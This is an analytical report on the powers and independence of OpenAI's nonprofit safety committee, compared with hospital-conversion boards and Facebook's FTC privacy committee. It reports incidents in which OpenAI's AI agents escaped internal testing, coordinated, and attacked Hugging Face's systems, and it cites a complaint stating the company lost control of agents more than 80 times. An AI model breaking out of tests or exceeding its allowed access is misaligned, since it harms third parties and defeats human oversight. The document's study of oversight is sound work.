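OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It said it was tightening controls on its research systems, which would slow its research, and was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their effects. Three days later a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July OpenAI added that it would go through the completed review with the committee and with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that assesses risks. It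 published a technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research, two outside AI safety organisations, published their own investigation.

These statements show that the committee received information after the attack, which corresponds to the weakest power in the Fairhaven example, being told. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "oversight", which could include stronger powers such as choosing what the review examined or refusing to accept its conclusions. It did not say in these statements that the committee had ordered a safeguard or stopped any work. The company chose what to say about the committee, and the committee did not give its own account.

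Not For Private Gain welcomed the committee's involvement but doubted that its members had the capacity to oversee such an investigation. It also thought the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that it called into question whether the PBC was considering only the mission when it made safety decisions. The public facts offer less support for this last point, because the charter clause forbids hurrying for commercial reasons but not misjudging the danger, and staff who let an evaluation continue may have done either.

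The attack by itself does not show that the committee was badly designed either. Models from Anthropic and Meta, which have different oversight arrangements, also got into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious of the three, partly because the agents coordinated and found previously unknown flaws, while the other incidents resulted from a contractor's configuration errors.

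### Did the committee have a part in the pauses or the Astra decisions?

In August OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it planned to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the work on Astra, its next flagship model, stayed on hold until it could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, AFP reported.

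It is unclear whether the committee asked for the August pauses, approved them or heard about them afterwards. Managers had their own reason to act, because they had concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stopping further development at that level.

The committee probably reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release. Kolter had described a final review as a normal step, and it would be strange to skip it for the first model that OpenAI had placed at the critical level. But this is an inference from testimony he gave four months earlier. It is also unclear whether the committee set any conditions for the release.

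If the committee did review Astra, it had little in writing to check the model against. The Preparedness Framework did not set out safeguards for models at the critical level, and OpenAI had planned to extend it before any model reached that level. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, but Not For Private Gain found in early September that the company had not extended it and was improvising protections for Astra, such as isolated test environments and extra monitoring. The version in force dated from April 2025, before the restructuring, and did not mention the committee's power to order safeguards or stop a release.

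A second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, covers OpenAI's duties under California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Under the California law, a developer that breaks its own framework can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain describes the Frontier Governance Framework as a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework that applies largely to models OpenAI has released to outside users. If so, internal testing, where the July attack happened, falls mostly under rules with no such penalty, which makes the committee's oversight of development more important.

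OpenAI paused some work again in September. In an essay published at the end of November, the company wrote that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its strongest models so that it could work on safety and security, and that the pause had set it back against its competitors, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests.

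It is not established whether the committee had a part in the September decisions. If it had used its strongest power, we would expect a finished model to be shelved, but careful managers would also shelve one without any committee. Even a press release crediting management would not settle the question, because the committee might have objected in private and let the company announce the result as its own decision.

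### Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for a second nonprofit-only director. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

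OpenAI does not appear to have chosen Christiano to avoid criticism. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and stressed that these numbers were rough and subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", of which the committee has so far offered little.

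If the other members are the same and the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter need only one vote from a member who also sits on the PBC's board. Before his appointment, Kolter needed two. The appointment had less effect on the nonprofit's full board, where two of the eleven directors now serve only the nonprofit and the other nine sit on both boards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

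The full board's makeup matters because it presumably chooses the committee's members and can change their authority. In July it had added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY. They joined both boards, and their banks are OpenAI customers. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It accepted that the PBC's board might still meet a narrow definition of independence, since Sam Altman is its only member who works for the company. But the ties give these directors an interest in the company's success that a regulator would try to keep out of a hospital's successor foundation. A director whose bank buys OpenAI's products would not necessarily vote for a hasty release, though, and banks have reasons to worry about AI that can break into computer systems.

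### Does the committee have its own staff?

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit works full-time on overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and those it announced were mainly for grantmaking and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He called the PBC "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

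Not For Private Gain took Taylor's words as a sign that OpenAI's leaders had lost sight of the nonprofit's oversight role. This may read too much into an answer about research staff, since a committee can check safety work without doing research. Still, Taylor, who chairs both boards, had an obvious chance to mention the committee and instead described the nonprofit as a body that gives away money.

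The *OpenAI Report Card* goes further and claims that the memorandum obliges the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. The memorandum only requires the PBC to give the nonprofit as a whole reasonable support, so PBC employees may already be helping the committee without any announcement. They would, however, be checking their own employer's work. The critics have a stronger case that the committee needs its own experts than that OpenAI has broken a promise by not hiring them.

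The nonprofit could certainly pay for committee staff. Its first tax filing since the restructuring listed holdings of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of this is OpenAI stock or rights to it. The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million in grants that year. It has hired more people in 2026, but it is unclear whether any work for the committee.

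### A letter to the committee from three dismissed employees

The committee has no staff of its own, so it relies heavily on what OpenAI's employees are willing to report. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers. About a week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They warned that the abrupt firings had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

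Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which OpenAI said the committee was overseeing. He says he tried to follow company policies that were still being written during the investigation. Mikita Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had asked the company to remove, and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking a story about Astra to the press. These accounts are their side of a personnel dispute, and outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had other grounds for the dismissals.

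They asked OpenAI to honour Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside organisations. The committee might be able to act on some of this by itself, because adopting a design that hides a model's reasoning is a safety decision about development. But it is unclear whether the committee's approval right covers research choices. It is also unclear whether the committee replied.

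### How critics rated the first year

Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 promises in the agreements with the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, which generally meant that it saw no sign of a breach but had no way to check. It rated three as potentially noncompliant. The remaining four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due. The table lists its ratings for the promises most relevant to the committee.

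| Promise | Rating in early September 2026 | Later developments |
|---|---|---|
| The committee can order safeguards and halt releases | Compliant, because of Kolter's testimony | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra shelved; the committee's part unclear |
| The committee has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | None known |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | California sued over the July attack on other legal grounds |
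| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | None known |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet due | Christiano joined on 9 September |
| The PBC reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Not yet due | No report known by early December |

The missing report was the natural place for OpenAI to answer most of these questions. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so its first year ended in late October 2026. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to define "safety and security", to disclose when the committee had delayed a model, and to explain how it had learned of the incidents before the July attack. The group also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and whether its rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI's finance chief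 expects in 2027 or sooner.

The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also reported that the company had dissolved four safety teams over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the July attack. Losing those teams would affect the committee directly, because part-time directors need staff who can explain test results to them.

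Other critics want the state to reopen the agreement. The Economic Security Project published a call by the EyesOnOpenAI coalition for Bonta to assess whether the nonprofit's governance provides independent oversight. Teri Olle, who speaks for a member of the coalition, said Bonta should "revisit his agreement with OpenAI". By contrast, when the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it wrote that the attorneys general had helped strengthen its governance and that the appointment built on their work.

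### People v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws, one that bans unfair and fraudulent business practices and one that lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

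Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the attack the result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

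In the complaint's opening summary, Bonta mentions neither the memorandum nor the committee. He refers to the nonprofit and the PBC together as "OpenAI" and does not separate the allegations against each. The nonprofit, whose committee was supposed to restrain the company, is a defendant alongside it.

He probably had practical reasons to rely on general laws. The PBC did not sign the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which lists no penalties. The unfair competition law carries penalties and applies to both defendants. To show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, he would also need evidence of what they considered. A nuisance claim depends more on the danger the company created.

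The complaint also gives some indication of how much the state can learn about OpenAI. The memorandum provides for quarterly meetings, but Bonta resorted to subpoenas when he investigated the attack. He says they produced only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the meetings took place, he evidently did not learn what he wanted to know from them. OpenAI disputes his description. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had found, and pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. His quoted reply did not mention the committee.

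A trial could reveal what the committee knew. Kolter described the delayed models only when he testified in a lawsuit, and the state's lawyers could ask him or his colleagues whether anybody told them about the crashed server before the evaluations resumed. The state and OpenAI already disagree about when the company understood what was happening. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

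Bonta defended the suit in his 22 November newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No further court action was publicly known by early December.

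## What does the hospital record predict for safety committees at converted AI labs?

The hospital record suggests that OpenAI's committee will have the most effect when the company wants to release a model, because a release is a single decision that somebody has to submit for approval. It will probably have much less effect on training, testing and staffing, where risk can grow through small decisions that nobody submits. The committee has stronger powers than any of the hospital boards had, but its members are less independent of the company than Dogwood's appointees were of HCA.

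### The eight questions applied to OpenAI's committee

The eight questions about a local body's terms can be asked about a safety committee with little change. Releasing a model replaces closing a ward, and the slow decline might be weaker testing or a shrinking safety team.

| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the members? | Weak | The nonprofit's board presumably does, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board |
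| Does the trigger cover slow decline? | Unclear | The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the clause on halting mentions only releases |
| Who controls the information? | Mixed | The chair sees what the PBC's directors see, but the company's staff decide what reaches the directors |
| Does it have its own staff, lawyers and money? | Weak so far | It has no known staff, although the nonprofit could easily pay for some |
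| Can it make the owner act? | Strong on one subject | It can require safeguards that the company did not propose |
| Who can sue? | Mixed | The nonprofit can presumably enforce its contract with the PBC, but most of the directors who would decide to sue also run the PBC |
| When do its powers expire? | Strong | No end date is known, and California's memorandum lasts until both sides agree in writing to end it |
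| Do its powers survive a resale? | Probably | The nonprofit must approve a sale of the company, but the effect of a stock market listing is unclear |

Half the members of Mission's Advisory Board came from a foundation with no ties to HCA, but the board could only refuse requests, and its main powers end in 2029. OpenAI's safety committee has far more power, but most of its members in late 2025 helped run the company it oversees.

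OpenAI's nonprofit also chooses all the PBC's directors, a power that no charity in the hospital cases had after a sale. If the PBC ignored the committee, the nonprofit could replace the PBC's board. That threat is hard to take seriously while nine people sit on both boards, but it would become more credible with each director who served only the nonprofit.

HCA can wait for its promise about the small hospitals to end in January 2029. The committee's authority over the PBC has no such end date, although the nonprofit's board could give up its controlling shares or change that authority. The committee's power covers every release, including those that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

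The committee's authority over "safety and security" may be weakest before a release. Not For Private Gain repeats a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes it cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If so, OpenAI made an important safety decision while designing the model, perhaps months before any final review. The OpenAI Charter, which the PBC had to adopt, promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. It is unclear whether the committee could insist that OpenAI keep this promise.

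Safety committee members are also part-time. A hospital trustee can walk through a ward and see empty beds, but a committee member needs somebody to explain what happened in a test.

Four predictions follow from this profile. Events up to early December 2026 helped to suggest them, so only later events can test them properly.

### Will the committee matter more for releases than for training?

OpenAI's safety committee will probably matter most for model releases and least for training, testing and staffing. OpenAI has to set a date for each release, and Kolter's testimony indicates that the committee reviews the model first. No similar event triggers a review when a safety team gradually shrinks.

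Suppose an AI lab has four analysts who read alerts from the system that monitors its AI agents. Each can read 50 alerts a day, and the system produces 200, so they read them all. Two analysts leave, and the lab does not replace them. It also runs more agents, and the alerts double to 400 a day. The two remaining analysts can read 100, or a quarter. The lab never proposes to weaken its monitoring, so its safety committee has no proposal to reject. When the next model comes up for release, its record looks clean, partly because fewer people were looking for problems.

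OpenAI's first year after the restructuring mostly fits the prediction. Both formal delays that Kolter described concerned models, while the July attack grew out of internal tests that staff had allowed to continue. Not For Private Gain adds that an employee admitted related incidents had been happening for some time, and that the head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack. Neither event would have required the committee's approval under any account of its powers that OpenAI has published.

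This pattern may be misleading, because a lawyer can easily ask whether the committee ever delayed a model but would need inside knowledge to ask about a change in test procedures. The public record will therefore tend to support the prediction even if the committee spends most of its time on training.

The prediction would fail if documents or testimony showed that the committee had ordered one of the training pauses of 2026, stopped an internal test or made OpenAI keep a safety team. It would also fail if the committee turned out to have little influence on releases. According to Not For Private Gain, some critics claim that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. If the committee saw a serious problem with that model and let it go out on schedule, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

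### Will OpenAI do more than the membership terms require?

OpenAI will probably be late to meet its promises about board membership, and will probably make as few changes as the wording allows. The hospital cases offer little direct evidence about membership terms, but they show that owners kept to the wording of their promises and did little more. HCA, for example, kept Mission's services open as it had promised, but with far fewer staff.

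The second nonprofit-only director, Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline, and no director with two seats gave one up. But a company that wanted only to satisfy the wording could have chosen someone much less critical of the industry. The prediction has held for the timing and the number of directors, but not for the choice of person.

The next test may come when Kolter or Christiano leaves. The California Attorney General's memorandum sets no deadline for OpenAI to replace a nonprofit-only director, so a seat could stay empty for months. The memorandum also requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, but it lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

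Adding a third nonprofit-only director would refute the prediction, because neither state requires one. A rule that most of the committee's members must not sit on the PBC's board would also refute it.

### Which law will regulators use?

Regulators will probably keep acting against OpenAI under general laws rather than enforcing the committee's terms. California's November lawsuit relies on laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. Florida's attorney general has sued over OpenAI's protections for minors, according to Not For Private Gain, although Florida is not a party to either state's agreement and could not have enforced the committee's terms.

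The hospital record is mixed on how much enforcement depends on the sale contract. Federal officials got HCA to produce a plan for Mission Hospital's emergency department by threatening its Medicare funding, which they could have done without a sale contract. But North Carolina's attorney general sued HCA under the contract. HCA had signed that contract, whereas OpenAI's PBC did not sign the California memorandum.

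The memorandum also leaves the state free to use other laws. Its terms do not determine either side's rights in other litigation, and in it the attorney general "reserves all rights and waives none". That wording made it easier to bring the November lawsuit without first proving that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

The prediction would fail if Bonta asked the San Francisco court to enforce the committee's approval right, or if Delaware sued over the charter clause that requires directors to consider only the mission. A settlement could make the result unclear. If California settled its general lawsuit by requiring OpenAI to provide staff for the committee or give it a clear say over internal testing, the state would have used general law to strengthen the committee.

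### What would a public offering change?

OpenAI's planned stock market listing will probably be the committee's hardest test. Shareholders would then see within hours how a delay affected the share price. The committee's members are not allowed to consider that effect, but employees, managers and journalists will, and some of the members will still sit on the PBC's board.

Selling new shares would also make it easier for other shareholders to remove a PBC director against the nonprofit's wishes. If votes are proportional to shares, the portion of the other shareholders' votes needed for removal would fall from about 90 percent, when the nonprofit owned 26 percent of the company, to about 78 percent if its stake shrank to 15 percent. Pressure over the share price is still a greater danger.

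Under the memorandum, the PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to create new shares that vote on directors, but it may authorise more Class B shares, or issue them to pay for acquisitions, without that approval. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to reduce the rights of its own controlling shares. A stock market listing that didn't reduce those rights might not require notice.

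A stock market listing could also help the committee. American securities rules generally require a company to file its important contracts with its prospectus, so investors might be the first outsiders to read the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Any director who later wanted to weaken the committee would have to do so in view of people who had bought shares on those terms.

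OpenAI had not listed its shares by early December 2026. The prediction would fail if the committee's contract remained unchanged after a listing and the committee then delayed an important product without losing any authority. It would also fail if the committee lost its powers earlier for some other reason, such as a change by the nonprofit's own board.

### Facebook's privacy committee

Facebook provides a way to check the hospital evidence against another industry, because a regulator required its board to create an oversight committee and later reported on the result. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, accused Facebook of breaking an earlier order about users' privacy. Facebook settled, agreeing to pay a $5 billion penalty and adopt new controls. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive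 Relief* (2019) required an Independent Privacy Committee of directors who were not executives or employees and who could understand a compliance programme.

Facebook's privacy committee had to meet at least four times a year. Managers had to brief it each quarter on new privacy risks and old ones they had not fixed. An outside assessor had to report to it every quarter, partly in a session without managers. Facebook could not appoint or remove the assessor without the committee's approval, and the assessor could not rely mainly on what managers said.

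The FTC also protected the committee's members from Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled most of the votes. A separate committee of independent directors chose the members. Shareholders needed two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg had, to remove a member for good-faith work on the committee, according to a majority statement from the FTC (2019).

| | Facebook's privacy committee | OpenAI's safety committee |
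|---|---|---|
| Members | Independent directors only | The chair may not sit on the PBC's board; other members may |
| Protection from removal | Two-thirds of shareholder votes | None known |
| Outside reviewer | An assessor who reports every quarter | None required |
| Power to stop a product | None in the order's section on the committee | Can halt a release |

Facebook's privacy committee had much of the independence and access to information that critics want for OpenAI's safety committee. According to the FTC's fact sheet, it would review all material privacy decisions and could remove the company's privacy compliance officers. The FTC's order did not change the members' ordinary duties as directors, whereas OpenAI's charter lets its committee's members disregard stockholders' profits.

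On 3 May 2023 the FTC told Meta, formerly Facebook, to explain why the agency should not make the order stricter. The FTC relied partly on the outside assessor's findings, as Bedoya (2023) noted in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya*. The assessor's first report, from July 2021, said that the main elements of a privacy programme were in place but that "substantial additional work" was necessary. In its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, the FTC said it had reason to believe Meta had not established an effective programme.

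The FTC also alleged that Facebook had misled users. Coding errors had let children talk to contacts their parents had not approved, and some apps kept receiving users' private data after Facebook said it had cut off their access. These allegations are weak evidence about the committee because they cover periods that ended by June 2020, and Facebook did not have to set up the committee until late August. The finding about the privacy programme is more relevant, though it draws on a report about the committee's first months.

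Meta's lawyer said at a November 2024 hearing that the company "vigorously" disputes the allegations (FTC transcript, 2024). The public version of the 2023 order has many redactions and does not mention the committee. The committee's members may have pressed managers to fix the gaps, or they may have listened to the briefings and done little.

One of the proposed changes bears directly on OpenAI. The FTC wanted to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The agency proposed giving this check to an outside professional rather than giving the board committee a veto. In 2024, Rhode Island's attorney general similarly reserved for his own office the decision on pledging hospital property.

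Enforcement has been slow here too, and more than three years after the FTC acted, the stricter terms were not in force. Meta argued that the FTC had no power to reopen the settlement, and an appeals court let that challenge proceed in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). In April 2026 the government was still asking a judge to reject Meta's latest attempt to block the agency (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). A separate constitutional challenge has been on hold since June 2025 (FTC, *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report*, 2026).

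Meta and OpenAI have since promised board committees voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says covers "internal controls, audits and board oversight". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is to name an independent board committee that receives reports from internal teams and outside evaluators and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

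The accord is not legally enforceable, although its one page allows for later laws (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). It calls for a committee that must see problems fixed, which resembles an initiative right, but nobody could go to court if a company ignored it. OpenAI could presumably use its existing committee. That committee would then have an outside evaluator under the accord, similar to Facebook's assessor.

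### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

A hospital conversion usually brings in an outside buyer, but OpenAI's conversion did not. Much of the hospital evidence is about a company with a distant headquarters that did not share the seller's purpose. OpenAI kept the same leaders, and some of its employees joined because of the mission. They may care more about a warning from the committee than HCA's managers cared about a local board.

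Because there was no buyer, the nonprofit also received shares, where a hospital's foundation would usually receive cash. Dogwood would have lost little if HCA's share price had fallen. OpenAI's nonprofit holds a stake worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, so a 5 percent fall after a delayed release would cost it about $10 billion. In March 2026 the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, a tenth of that loss. The committee's members may not weigh the money when they decide about safety, but the nonprofit's other directors have to consider it when they work on grants.

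Harm from AI may also arrive much faster and spread further. Mission's emergency department got worse over several years, while doctors wrote letters and ambulance crews recorded their waiting times. Outside pressure eventually had some effect because people could see the harm. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in one weekend, and that OpenAI needed about a week to realise its own models were responsible. A committee that relies on complaints from the public could act too late. The people at risk may also live anywhere, so there is no town whose residents could fill half the seats.

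Competition also limits a safety committee more than a hospital board. A board that keeps Fairhaven's maternity ward open preserves that service for the town, whereas if OpenAI's committee halts a dangerous model, another company may release a similar one a few months later. The committee can reduce the risk from OpenAI's own models, and perhaps set an example, but it cannot protect the public from the rest of the industry.

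Finally, OpenAI is a sample of one, because no other large AI lab has a committee that attorneys general required when a nonprofit restructured. Anthropic's trust did not come from a conversion. All four predictions could come true because of the personalities of Kolter, Christiano and Altman, or fail because of one unusually determined chair.

### Why the committee might do better than the hospital boards

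The best reason for optimism is that a refusal accomplishes more in AI than in a hospital. If Fairhaven's board refuses to let the chain close the maternity ward, the ward still needs obstetricians, nurses and money every day, and the board can't supply them. If OpenAI's committee refuses to release a model, the model stays unreleased without the committee doing anything more. Hospital boards had vetoes but needed the power to make owners spend money, whereas a veto is enough for a safety committee to prevent some of the worst outcomes.

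OpenAI's committee is also well placed to refuse a model, because models seem to come before it routinely and the charter supports a director who puts safety before profit. Two members, including Christiano, serve only the nonprofit and know the technology well enough to question the company's engineers.

Kolter's testimony is the main evidence that this works in practice, and he was describing his own committee. But he testified under oath, and the two delays are more than any hospital board in these cases is known to have achieved with a veto. The argument is much weaker for harm that begins before a release. An unreleased model can still escape from a test, and preventing that takes daily work by people the committee does not employ.

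### Why it might do worse

One reason for pessimism is that the foundation's appointees at Mission had no stake in HCA and still did not stop the staffing cuts. OpenAI's committee is less independent of the company, and a majority of its members may still have seats on the PBC's board. They would have to judge decisions that they, or colleagues they see every month, had already approved. They also know that most of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 lost their board seats when he returned.

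Secrecy makes this worse, because the committee's contract is private and the PBC could skip a vote without the public noticing, while still telling the public that the committee oversees its reviews. A weak committee could be worse than none if it persuaded legislators that somebody was already checking the company.

The timing of the July attack supports the pessimists, because it began only a week after the agents crashed OpenAI's internal server. To prevent the attack, part-time directors without staff would have had to hear about the crash, understand what it meant and order the tests to stop within days. OpenAI's committee might not get a second chance to act, whereas a hospital board that overlooks one quarter's figures usually gets one before the ward is empty.
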